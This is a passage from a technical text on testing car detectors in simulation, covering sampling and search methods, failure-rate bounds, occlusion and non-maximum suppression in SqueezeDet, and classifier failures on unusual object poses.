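The two columns are inconsistent. Random sampling found one failure in every 97 images, so 30 seconds per failure means about 0.3 seconds per image. Halton sampling found one in every 35, so 92 seconds per failure means about 2.6 seconds per image. The times per image should be nearly equal, because computing a Halton point takes almost no time, and pasting the cars and running the detector should take equally long with either method. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the longer times to greater diversity needing more iterations. That would explain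 the 92 seconds, but by their image counts Halton sampling needed far fewer iterations per failure. They don't reconcile the figures, which may come from different runs or settings. Halton sampling found almost three times as many failures per image but took three times as long per failure, so the experiment can't settle which method a tester should use.

The minimum distance made little difference to the yield. Changing the background or a single car already adds 1 to the distance, so the rule could only exclude failures with the same background and the same cars. The difference between 103 and 96 could also easily be due to chance. The guided search found more failures, 329, but it needed a table filled by an earlier search, so a fair comparison would include the work done in both searches.

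Cross-entropy sampling found the most severe failures, though Dreossi and colleagues give neither a yield nor a time for it. The detector's mean precision was 37 per cent and its mean recall 49 per cent on those images, compared with 62 and 74 per cent on failures from uniform random sampling, and 74 and 84 per cent on failures kept a minimum distance apart.

### Searching with feedback

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) combined these pieces in one toolkit. The user supplies a scenario, a simulator and a requirement, and chooses a sampler. The sampler picks a set of parameters, and VerifAI sends them to the simulator, which runs the scene and returns the result. A monitor then scores how well the result meets the requirement. If the result fails the requirement, VerifAI adds the parameters to a table of counterexamples, which the user can search for common features.

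VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so the same search can run on different simulators. One of its published counterexamples is an image from the cut-and-paste generator in which SqueezeDet detected one car where there were two.

The toolkit is mainly for testing whole vehicles, though, because it is difficult to write a formal requirement for perception alone. In one example, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. The search varied the positions, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the moving one. When the broken-down vehicle was orange, the network missed the cones, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

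Passive samplers, such as uniform random sampling, Halton sequences and ordinary draws from a Scenic program, ignore the scores. An active sampler uses each score to choose later scenes, which requires a score with more than two values. For the silver hatchback, the tester could use the best IoU minus 0.5, so that a negative score means failure. A fall from 0.3 to 0.05 as the car turns would then suggest turning it further, whereas a pass-or-fail monitor would give both scenes the same result. The IoU score has a similar weakness when the detector misses the car entirely, because it is then always −0.5, however close the detector came to finding the car. Including the confidence of the nearest discarded box would help guide the search in those cases.

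VerifAI's active samplers use cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. *D4+* (2025), which used VerifAI and Scenic with CARLA to find dangerous driving manoeuvres, describes both. Bayesian optimisation uses the scenes tested so far to build a fast statistical model that predicts the score of each untested scene and how uncertain that prediction is. The search renders a scene whose predicted score is either bad or uncertain, updates the model with the result and repeats. This is worthwhile when each simulation takes a lot of computation, but the model becomes harder to fit as the number of scene parameters grows.

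### Many failures or varied failures

Active search tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Suppose a detector misses cars about 70 metres away and cars close by on the far left. A cross-entropy search draws 100 scenes, and the ten worst happen to include eight distant cars. The next 100 scenes will contain more distant cars and fewer close ones, and after a few rounds nearly all the scenes will show cars at 70 metres. The search will have a high yield but may never return to the close cars.

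In the VerifAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for finding varied counterexamples and active samplers for finding similar ones quickly. Similar failures help show where a fault begins and ends, but they add little to a survey of a detector's weaknesses, since 300 near-copies may all have the same cause.

A search can also aim for variety directly. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Its genetic algorithm keeps scenes that produce wrong answers and scenes that differ from earlier ones, then makes the next generation by changing single features or recombining the features of two scenes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain over random search depended on how failure was defined. The share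 of scenes with at least one wrong answer rose from 38 to 60 per cent, while the share with a weighted score of 0.8 or less rose from 1.5 to 15 per cent.

The gain did not reduce the variety of failures in that experiment. Sorokin and Friedl sorted the failures into clusters by appearance and found that both methods had found failures in every cluster for Gemini. The systems tested were not car detectors, and most of the features had only a few possible values, which makes variety easier to achieve than with continuous positions and angles. But the same two-part objective would work for a detector.

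### How often does the detector fail?

Finding failures and estimating their frequency are different tasks. To estimate the frequency, the tester draws scenes independently from the scenario and counts the failures. The 103 failures in 10,000 uniform random images give a rate of 1.03 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. This rate applies to images in which a desert and an indoor car park appear equally often, and it may be far from the rate on any real road.

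When no scene fails, the result still limits the rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent scenes all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 scenes without a failure, the tester can say that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenes without a failure, or 25 hours at three seconds each. The bound doesn't apply to a Halton sequence, because its points aren't independent, and it doesn't cover scenes that the scenario leaves out.

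A guided search gives no such estimate. Finding no failures doesn't bound the failure rate, because the search may have looked only in a region where the detector works. Importance sampling, from which the cross-entropy method developed, can correct for this bias if we know how likely the search was to draw each scene. If the search draws a scene 20 times as often as the scenario would, a failure there counts as a twentieth of a failure. The correction doesn't work when the search has stopped visiting a region where the detector fails, because weighting can't account for failures that were never observed.

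Using the two methods in turn is often simpler. A guided search might show that the detector has trouble with low sun. The tester then writes a scenario in which the sun is always low and samples scenes from it at random. If the detector fails in 10 per cent of those scenes, and low sun makes up 2 per cent of driving, the condition adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The 2 per cent figure must come from traffic and weather records, because the simulator can't supply it.

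### Language models and image generators

Recent work tries to automate both scenario writing and image generation. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes at writing Scenic programs for CARLA. In *Chat2Scenic* (2026), a language model writes a scenario over several rounds and looks up reference material as it goes. Both papers deal with driving scenarios in general, and testing a camera detector would still require a pass rule and a search method. The likely danger is a program that runs but describes the wrong scene. For example, if the model omitted `relative to roadDirection`, the code would be valid but the car would face north. Looking at a few rendered scenes would quickly reveal that mistake, but a wrong probability is much harder to see.

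Image generators can also replace the simulator. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) started with a photograph of a car and used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, to repaint everything around the car. They used text prompts to specify conditions such as fog, snow, glare or night. At each step, the program also adjusted the noise to increase the detector's error. In 6.58 per cent of the finished images, the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or reported things that weren't there.

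The car's pixels never change, so its original bounding box remains correct. But the car also keeps its original lighting, so a car lit by daylight may appear in a night scene with no fog or darkness over it. Some images also contained uneven road markings or unnatural text. A failure on such an image could come from the weather, the lighting mismatch or the odd details.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates the whole road scene. The researchers tested it on YOLOv8, a 2023 detector. A diffusion model trained on real street images first generates a scene from a KITTI layout. The method then trains a small helper network for that one image, over up to 2,500 steps. Each step changes the image slightly to push the detector towards a chosen wrong class, while a penalty keeps the image close to the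 first version. Across their image classification and detection tasks combined, the researchers report 20 to 100 per cent more relevant failures than with two earlier generators, at a similar running time.

This search considers only the detector's five most confident boxes and counts a failure when their classes change from those in the first version. It doesn't measure whether the boxes are in the right place, and it compares the detector with its own earlier output instead of with known positions. Human judges therefore had to check whether the objects in the pictures were still what they were supposed to be. The method also needs access to the detector's internals to calculate how each change affects the result, whereas a search over scene parameters needs only the detector's output.

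Restyling a simulator's images with a generative model can make the labels wrong. Sorokin and Friedl left such models out of their search because, in preliminary tests on rendered car interiors, the models sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side.

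## What goes wrong when one car overlaps another?

In camera images of slow traffic, nearer cars often hide part of farther ones (occlusion), and their boxes intersect (overlap). A detector may then draw a poor box, miss the farther car, or report the two cars as one. Fremont and colleagues thought that a car substantially hidden behind another was an obvious hard case, and in 2019 they used Scenic to test SqueezeDet on it. They ran two versions of the experiment, and SqueezeDet failed differently in each.

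### A program for overlapping pairs

The scenario takes five lines. In current Scenic syntax, again without the line that loads the cars and roads, it looks like this:

```
turn = Range(-10, 10) deg
ego = new Car with roadDeviation turn
near = new Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(turn)
side = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
new Car beyond near by (side, Range(4, 10)), with roadDeviation resample(turn)
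```

Each car points up to 10 degrees away from the direction of the road, and `resample` gives each one its own angle. The third line puts the nearer car on a road somewhere in the camera's view. The last line puts the other car 4 to 10 metres farther along the camera's line of sight and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to the left or right. These distances are measured between the cars' centres, so two 4.2-metre hatchbacks in line have at most about 6 metres between their bumpers.

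The sideways shift keeps the farther car at least partly visible. Suppose the camera described earlier faces two hatchbacks of the same width, one 20 metres ahead and the other 27, both seen squarely from behind. The near car is 58 pixels wide and the far one 43. At the program's smallest shift, 1.25 metres, 52 per cent of the far car is visible. At about 2.1 metres the boxes no longer touch, so some scenes from this program may contain no overlap. That should happen less often than the example suggests, because a turned car looks wider. Fremont and colleagues found that the average IoU between the two cars' true boxes was much higher than in scenes where the cars were placed independently.

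### Badly drawn boxes or missed cars

For the first version, Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images from the *Driving in the Matrix* collection, which was already known to produce detectors that work on real photographs. The collection's images are screenshots that a program took while the game's own driver steered a car around at random. The researchers then tested the network on 200 other images from the collection and 200 from the overlap program.

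For the second version, described in their appendix, they trained SqueezeDet on images from a Scenic program that places two cars independently. Each test set had 400 images. The table gives percentages averaged over eight training runs.

| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | Random driving | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 |
| Random driving | Overlapping pairs | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
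| Two cars | Two cars | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 |
| Two cars | Overlapping pairs | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |

In the first version, precision was ten points lower on the overlapping pairs than on the random-driving images. Fremont and colleagues took this as a sign that the network drew worse boxes around overlapping cars, even though its training images included many of them. But recall was much higher on the overlapping pairs, which were supposed to be harder, and so was the area under the precision-recall curve, at 61.7 against 36.1. The test sets differ in more than overlap, since every overlap image has exactly two cars, whereas a random-driving image can have many. Fremont and colleagues suggest that this explains the higher recall.

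That makes the precision figures hard to interpret too. Precision is averaged over images, so one wrong box lowers an image with two correct detections from 1 to 0.67, but an image with six correct detections only to 0.86. The same number of wrong boxes per image can therefore lower precision more on the overlapping set.

Another possible cause is a mismatch in the labels. The random-driving labels were built from each vehicle's visible pixels. If the labels on the Scenic images covered each car's full extent, a network trained on the random-driving images would draw boxes smaller than the labels for partly hidden cars. With the hatchbacks at 20 and 27 metres and a shift of 1.25 metres, a perfect box around the visible part would have an IoU of 0.52 with the full-extent label. With the cars at 10 and 17 metres, it would have an IoU of 0.34 and count as an error. Some of the "badly drawn"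 boxes may therefore have fit the visible part of the car well.

The second version is a cleaner comparison, because both test sets have two cars per image and come from the same software. Recall fell from 95.7 to 82.1 per cent with forced overlap, while precision hardly changed. The network missed about 34 of the 800 cars in the test set without forced overlap and about 143 of the 800 in the set with it. If it always found the nearer car, those 143 misses were 36 per cent of the farther cars.

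Most of those 143 cars can't have received a misplaced box. Each such box would have halved the precision in an image where the network found the other car, and a mean precision of 94.6 per cent leaves room for roughly 43 of them in 400 images. About 100 cars or more must therefore have had no box of their own. So while the first version suggests badly drawn boxes, the second, which is much better evidence about overlap itself, shows missed cars.

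### Adding overlapping images to the training set

Fremont and colleagues then replaced 5 per cent of the random-driving images, 250 out of 5,000, with images from the overlap program. Precision on overlapping pairs rose from 62.8 ± 6.1 to 68.9 ± 3.2, and recall from 65.7 ± 4.0 to 67.3 ± 2.4. On the random-driving test images, precision went from 72.9 to 73.1, and recall from 37.1 to 37.0.

The strength of this result depends on whether the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the 6.1-point gain in precision has a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1 to 11 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The gain in recall is no larger than its standard error. If the ± figures are standard errors, even the gain in precision could easily be due to chance.

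The area under the precision-recall curve gives firmer support. It rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on overlapping pairs and went from 36.1 ± 1.1 to 36.0 ± 1.0 on the random-driving images. If the ± values are standard deviations, these figures show a clear improvement on overlapping pairs and rule out a loss of much more than a point on the random-driving images.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. The 250 new images contained overlapping cars, but they also had Scenic's camera position and labels, which the overlap test used too. Adding 250 ordinary Scenic images instead would have shown how much of the gain came from overlap.

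All the images in the second version came from Scenic, so this problem doesn't arise. Fremont and colleagues replaced 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the training set while keeping its size fixed.

| Overlapping share of training images | Recall, two cars | Recall, overlapping pairs | Precision, overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 94.6 ± 1.1 |
| 10% | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 | 93.9 ± 2.5 |
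| 20% | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 89.7 ± 1.4 | 96.2 ± 0.5 |
| 30% | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 | 96.0 ± 1.6 |

When overlapping images made up 30 per cent of the training set, recall on overlapping pairs rose by 8 points, and the number of missed cars fell from about 143 to 79. The gain is large compared with the spread, whichever way the ± figures are read. Replacing the first 10 per cent of the training images added 4.8 points, the next 10 per cent added 2.8 and the last 10 per cent added 0.4. Recall on ordinary two-car scenes did not fall. For each run, Fremont and colleagues reported the highest precision and recall among several stages of training, which probably makes every row look slightly better than it should. The test pairs also came from the same program as the new training pairs, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of overlap.

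### How non-maximum suppression can delete a real car

A detector usually produces several boxes for each car. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) attributes this to a training strategy that rewards multiple detections per object. According to Wu and colleagues, SqueezeDet instead assigns each true box only to the reference box that overlaps it most, and its training lowers the confidence of unassigned reference boxes. Duplicates still occur because there are nine reference boxes at each grid point and a grid point about every 17 pixels, so neighbouring boxes cover nearly the same part of the image.

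Non-maximum suppression removes them. *FeatureNMS* (2020) describes the classical procedure:

1. Sort all the boxes by confidence and start an empty list of final detections.
2. Take the highest-scoring box that remains and compute its IoU with every box on the final list.
3. Add it to the list if every IoU is below a threshold *N*, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until no boxes remain.

Two boxes that overlap heavily probably show the same object, so the procedure deletes the one with the lower score. When they show two different cars, the deleted box is often the one around the partly hidden car.

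For two equal boxes, *w* pixels wide and *d* pixels apart sideways, setting the IoU of (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*) equal to *N* gives

*d* = *w* (1 − *N*) / (1 + *N*).

*N* is often set to 0.5, but SqueezeDet usually uses 0.4, which deletes more boxes. At 0.4, *d* is 0.43*w*, so the detector deletes one of two equal boxes if they are closer together than that. For hatchbacks 38 pixels wide, this distance is 16 pixels. If two of them are closer, the detector reports only one, even if it located both perfectly.

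Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reduce the critical distance to a quarter of a width, but more duplicates would remain, like the three boxes SqueezeDet drew around a single car. No threshold can reliably separate duplicates from neighbours, because two boxes on one car can overlap less than the boxes of two different cars.

Soft suppression lowers the score of a box that overlaps a more confident one, instead of deleting the box. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* explains that this method treats the overlapping box as less likely to be correct, but still possibly correct. A common version multiplies the score by exp(−IoU²/σ). With σ = 0.5 and an IoU of 0.5, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.49, and the confidence threshold then determines whether the second car is still detected. *FeatureNMS* learns a numerical description of what each box contains and uses it along with overlap to decide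 whether two boxes show the same object.

### Does suppression explain SqueezeDet's misses?

Suppression probably causes only a few of the missed detections. For two hatchbacks seen squarely from behind, the overlap program never produces true boxes with an IoU above about 0.21, at any distance. If both cars are turned 10 degrees and look about 2.5 metres wide, the IoU can reach about a third, which is still below the 0.4 threshold. Suppression would therefore keep both boxes if the network drew them accurately.

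When two cars are side-on, however, suppression can delete one of their boxes. This would happen with one hatchback 20 metres from the camera and another 4 metres beyond it, shifted by 1.25 metres, because their boxes have an IoU of 0.49. Such views can occur at junctions, but the program draws its positions from all the visible road, where most cars should face roughly towards or away from the camera.

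The retraining results also count against suppression as the whole cause. Fremont and colleagues changed the training images but not the suppression step, and recall rose by 8 points, so a detector that uses suppression can find the recovered cars. Suppression may still have deleted some of their boxes before retraining, if the network had drawn the far car's box too close to the near car's. After retraining, more accurate boxes would have overlapped less and been kept.

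Wu and colleagues' results on KITTI suggest the same thing. They measured recall, the share of real objects with a matching box, among SqueezeDet's raw candidates before suppression. With all 15,048 candidates, recall was 91 per cent across cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The other 9 per cent had no adequate box among the candidates, so suppression can't have caused those misses. With only the 64 most confident candidates, recall was a little over 80 per cent. That cut is made before suppression, and it too can remove a hidden car if its boxes have low scores.

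### Missing evidence and mixed features

The simplest explanation for a missed car is that too little of it is visible. A network that learned from whole cars may rely on a pair of tail lights, a number plate or the full outline of the roof. When half the car is hidden, some of these features are missing and the confidence score falls. Retraining can teach the network to use one tail light and a strip of bodywork, which fits the gain that Fremont and colleagues found, but it can't help when almost none of the car is visible.

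A hidden edge also makes the box harder to place. If the label covers the car's full extent, the network must estimate where the hidden side ends. SqueezeDet's confidence score includes the box's predicted fit, so an uncertain edge also lowers the score. A hidden edge could therefore lead to a badly drawn box in one experiment and a missing box in another, depending on whether the score stays above the threshold.

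The network might also predict a box that mixes the two cars. Each grid point's features summarise a patch of the image, and where cars overlap, the patch contains parts of both. SqueezeDet's training penalises the squared error of each box coordinate. If the features leave it unclear which of two positions is right, the average of the two has the lowest expected squared error, but it may fit neither car.

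Suppose two cars have boxes 60 pixels wide, with centers 48 pixels apart. Their IoU is only 0.11, so suppression would keep both. A box halfway between them has an IoU of 0.43 with each, which is too low to match either car at the 0.5 threshold but high enough for suppression at 0.4. If the halfway box has the highest score, suppression deletes both correct boxes, leaving two missed cars and a false detection. SqueezeDet's training should give such a box a low score, because it fits neither car well, so this outcome may be rare. We can't tell how often it happens from the precision and recall figures in the Scenic experiment.

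### Sliding one car out from behind another

A simulator can help separate these causes by changing the occlusion in small steps. The tester keeps the near hatchback at 20 metres and the far one at 27, and slides the far one sideways. The camera is at roof height and views both cars from behind, which gives the following geometry.

| Sideways shift | Far car visible | IoU of the two true boxes |
|---|---|---|
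| 0.50 m | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.66 m | 19% | 0.40 |
| 0.75 m | 24% | 0.37 |
| 1.00 m | 38% | 0.28 |
| 1.25 m | 52% | 0.21 |
| 1.50 m | 66% | 0.14 |
| 2.00 m | 94% | 0.02 |

If the network drew perfect boxes, a suppression threshold of 0.4 would cause an abrupt failure at 0.66 metres and have no effect beyond that distance. Missing evidence should cause a more gradual decline, and where it occurs should vary with the car model and the lighting. If the detector already misses the far car at 1.25 metres, suppression of accurate boxes can't be the reason.

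The tester should save the candidate boxes from before suppression as well as the final boxes. If a good, confident box for the far car is among the candidates but not the final boxes, suppression deleted it. If the good box has a very low score, the network probably had too little evidence. A candidate that straddles both cars suggests that the network mixed evidence from the two. The tester can repeat suppression on the saved candidates with any threshold, without rendering the scene again.

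A further test replaces the near car with a plain panel of the same outline. The panel hides exactly the same pixels of the far car, but there is no second car to mix with it and no second box to suppress its box. If the detector now finds the far car, the problem lay in the interaction between the two cars. If it still misses the car, missing evidence is the more likely cause, though a blank panel in the road is unusual and could itself disturb the network. A milder test changes the colour of one car. The boundary between two silver cars is weak, so if recall improves when one is made red, the network was probably having trouble telling them apart.

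### Detectors without a suppression step

Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression. In the DETR family, training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction and sets the target for every other prediction to "no object", so the network learns to avoid duplicates. Some recent YOLO versions use a similar one-to-one pairing and can also run without suppression.

A detector without suppression has no fixed limit on how much two reported boxes may overlap, but it still can't see the hidden part of a car. The network must also determine whether two similar predictions show one car or two, and it can get that wrong. SqueezeDet's recall of 82.1 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how a current detector would do on the same pairs. The sliding test would show the difference most clearly at shifts below 0.66 metres, where a detector without suppression could still report both cars,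 while SqueezeDet would lose one even if both its boxes were perfect.

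## Which vehicle orientations do networks fail to recognise?

A detector can also miss a fully visible car if the car is on its side or in another pose that rarely appears in photographs. In the best-known test of this, *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 familiar objects at random positions and angles. They tested image classifiers, which don't draw boxes around objects. A network that recognised most of the objects upright misclassified about 97 per cent of the random poses. How much this matters for driving depends on which poses they sampled and what they counted as an error.

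### Thirty objects and six numbers

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic. Most are vehicles, such as a school bus, a minivan and a trailer truck, but the set also includes a traffic light, a park bench and a tiger cat. Their main network was Inception-v3, a Google classifier that assigns each picture one of 1,000 labels. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

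They first checked that the network could recognise the 3D models by rendering each one upright, turned in steps of 30 degrees, at three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.2 per cent of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, so rendering alone did not prevent recognition.

Six numbers then set the object's pose: its sideways position, height, distance, yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tipping to one side). The program sampled each angle from the full circle and kept the object's centre inside the frame. The background was plain grey, so the network couldn't use the surroundings to identify the object. A picture counted as an error if the network's top label was not the object's class.

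Each object appeared in three million random poses, a million at each of three brightness levels. Inception-v3 recognised the median object in 3.09 per cent of them. It did worse on many vehicles, recognising the jeep in 0.29 per cent of poses, the minivan in 0.66 per cent and the sports car in 2.5 per cent, but it recognised the umbrella in 49.9 per cent. Its wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 labels. They tended to have lower confidence than correct answers, with a median of 0.21 against 0.41, so a confidence threshold would have removed many of them.

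People seldom photograph vehicles in such positions, which probably explains much of the result. Alcorn and colleagues compared misclassified poses of the school bus, garbage truck and mobile phone with all the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs in each class, and found no close match. Retraining on misclassified poses improved recognition of the same 30 objects, but helped much less with new ones.

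### How much of the failure is due to orientation?

To see which of the six numbers mattered most, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They drew 100 new values for one number at a time, keeping the other five fixed. The table gives medians across the objects.

| Number changed | New poses that failed | Smallest change that caused an error |
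|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Height | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the box's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

Changing only the distance caused as many errors as changing only the roll, so the 97 per cent does not measure the effect of orientation alone. For the silver hatchback at 30 metres, a 5.4 per cent change in its area in the image corresponds to moving it by about 80 centimetres. But distance can't explain all the errors either, because when Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on three footballs, which look much the same from every side, the error rates were only 4 to 5 per cent. A tilted vehicle may be recognisable only at some distances, whereas a ball is easy to recognise at nearly all of them.

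The angles in the table are measured from starting poses found by the random search. Many of these poses were probably tilted already, and so may have been near the edge of the range that the network can handle. The angles therefore don't show that an upright car is 8 degrees away from being unrecognisable. Later evidence for nearly upright objects is more reassuring. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tilted objects by up to 10 degrees and offered five newer classifiers a choice of two labels. The classifiers chose correctly 91 to 100 per cent of the time.

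### Following a slope to a bad pose

Alcorn and colleagues also looked for poses that would produce a particular wrong label, such as a bus that the network calls a spatula. They measured the network's distance from that answer with a loss *L*, which falls as the probability of the chosen label rises. For each pose parameter *w*, they estimated the slope of the loss by rendering the object twice:

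∂*L*/∂*w* ≈ [*L*(*w* + *h*/2) − *L*(*w* − *h*/2)] / *h*,

with *h* = 0.001. The program then moved every parameter slightly in the direction that lowered the loss, and repeated this for 100 steps. It stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. That made nine parameters and 18 renderings a step.

This search reached the chosen label in 92 per cent of trials for the median object and label, compared with 78 per cent for random search. Using a renderer that calculates the slopes directly succeeded in only 32 per cent. It should have been more efficient, but its slopes were noisy. Alcorn and colleagues caution that the 32 per cent figure isn't strictly comparable, because the two renderers drew the objects slightly differently. With only six pose parameters, a search that treats the renderer as a black box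 works well.

### From a wrong label to a missed vehicle

Alcorn and colleagues then tested other networks on 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90 per cent confidence. The median error rates were 99.9 per cent for AlexNet and 99.4 per cent for ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. But AlexNet also failed on 99.7 per cent of ordinary random poses, so these results are weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than they seem. The wrong labels are more informative, because ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7 per cent of its errors, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels.

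They tested only one detector, YOLOv3, which was released in 2018 and trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with boxes around objects from 80 classes. They used the 13 objects that had a matching COCO class and that YOLOv3 recognised well when upright. On average, it failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3. That average includes an umbrella and a pair of jeans (for which the correct answer was "person"), both of which YOLOv3 got right about two-thirds of the time. It did much worse on the five large road vehicles.

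| Vehicle | Correct when upright, at all yaw angles | Correct on poses Inception-v3 got right | Correct on poses Inception-v3 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate car | 94% | 100% | 17% |
| Police van | 100% | 83% | 4% |
| Removal van | 100% | 80% | 1% |
| Trailer truck | 100% | 73% | 2% |
| School bus | 100% | 60% | 0.3% |

To pass, YOLOv3 had to find a single object in the picture and label it correctly. Alcorn and colleagues did not measure IoU, so a badly placed box could pass if its label was right. If YOLOv3 boxed an overturned bus perfectly but called it a truck, that counted as a failure, even though an automated vehicle that brakes for any large object in its lane would still have stopped. Drawing no box at all also counted as a failure, but in that case the camera would have given the vehicle no warning. The published figures don't separate these two kinds of failure, so 75.5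 per cent is not the rate at which YOLOv3 missed vehicles.

A tester can separate missed vehicles from mislabelled ones by matching boxes twice, once with the class and once without it. Suppose the detector puts a good box around 80 of 100 overturned vehicles but labels only 30 of them correctly. Its recall is 30 per cent if the label must be correct and 80 per cent if any label counts. The second figure matters more for emergency braking, but the label still matters for predicting movement. If an overturned van is labelled as a pedestrian, the planner may predict that it will move like one.

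### Searches that test a detector directly

In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018) searched for scenes in which YOLOv3 fails. They placed one upright object in the middle of a street scene in the graphics program Blender and varied eight numbers: the camera's distance and two viewing angles, the two angles of the light, and three values for the object's colour. A scene counted as a failure if the detector's highest confidence for the correct class was 0.3 or less. This rule ignores the position of the box and treats a wrong label as a miss.

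The search method trains a network to generate scenes on which the detector fails. The program renders 20,000 random scenes for each class and keeps the 100 on which the detector's confidence is lowest. One network, the generator, then learns to produce sets of eight numbers that resemble those for the 100 scenes, while a second network learns to distinguish the generated sets from the originals. A repeated version adds the generator's scenes to the pool and runs the process again. The table gives the share of scenes on which YOLOv3 failed.

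| Class | Random scenes | Bayesian optimisation | Generator | Generator, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 49.9% | 42.0% | 81.6% | 67.4% |
| Bus | 65.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Truck | 70.8% | 75.6% | 90.8% | 100% |

The generator's scenes also varied much less than the random ones, with about a fifth of the spread in scene parameters on average across the 12 classes tested. A rate of 100 per cent may therefore come from a small group of similar views.

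YOLOv3 failed on half of the random scenes with an upright car, which is surprising because it had recognised Alcorn and colleagues' upright vehicles almost every time. The rates are somewhat uncertain. Across the 20,000 random scenes per class, the failure rates were 39.8 per cent for cars, 53.1 for buses and 56.8 for trucks, and Hamdi and colleagues don't explain why these are lower than the random rates in the table. Even the lower rates are high, and the quality of the car models is probably one reason.

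In a further test, Hamdi and colleagues fixed the colour and distance and compared a simple car model with a detailed, fully textured one. The detector failed on 70.4 per cent of random views of the simple model and 26.0 per cent of those of the detailed one. They then trained a generator on each model to produce views. The views learned for the simple car caused failures in 96.4 per cent of scenes with that car, but in none with the detailed one. The views learned for the detailed car caused failures with both models, at rates of 88.8 and 90.4 per cent. A tester who used only the simple model would therefore have collected hundreds of failures that disappear with a more detailed one.

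YOLOv3 failed most often on views looking down at the front or rear of the object, especially when the light gave a strong reflection. A camera on a car rarely captures another car from this angle, though one high in a lorry's cab comes closer. To test whether such failures occur outside the simulation, Hamdi and colleagues photographed a toy motorbike under a desk lamp. YOLOv3 failed on 21 per cent of the photographs taken from views the search had found in simulation, and on 4.3 per cent of those taken from random views.

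Viewpoint searches can also start from photographs of a real object. From about 100 pictures, a program can learn a neural radiance field, which predicts how the object looks from any direction, and then search for camera positions that fool a classifier. The search is designed to favour a wide spread of positions, because nobody can hold a real camera at exactly the planned spot. In one experiment with 100 digital objects, random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 54 per cent of the time. The best viewpoint from the search fooled it for 98 of the objects in the learned reconstruction, and for 91 when the original objects were rendered from the same positions. The search also succeeded for seven of eight physical objects, but failed completely for an orange, which has no unusual side. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023)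 turned this kind of search into a training method and reported significant improvements for several classifiers.

### How much of the weakness remains?

Classifiers have improved considerably since 2018. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 of them on 17 objects, including a fire engine, a jeep and a tractor. Each object was rotated about one axis at a time and kept at a fixed size. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower on the rotated objects than on objects within 10 degrees of upright. The best network, trained on 300 million images, lost 14.5 points, and the worst lost 45.5. Every network was least accurate at rotations of about 90 degrees.

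They then rotated the objects about all three axes at once and also varied their size, which comes closer to the random poses of *Strike (with) a Pose*. The best network still got 75 per cent right, while the weakest scored 78 percentage points lower than on upright objects. For most networks, accuracy on these objects was the product of the accuracies for rotation and resizing alone. For example, a network that recognises 80 per cent of rotated objects and 90 per cent of resized ones would recognise about 72 per cent of objects that are both.

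The amount of training data mattered in these experiments, but the type of network made little difference. *OOD-CV* (2021) is a collection of real photographs for testing classification, detection and pose estimation under conditions absent from the training set, including unfamiliar poses. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended this collection and also found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers. The methods then available for making networks more robust had only marginal effects, and some made them worse.

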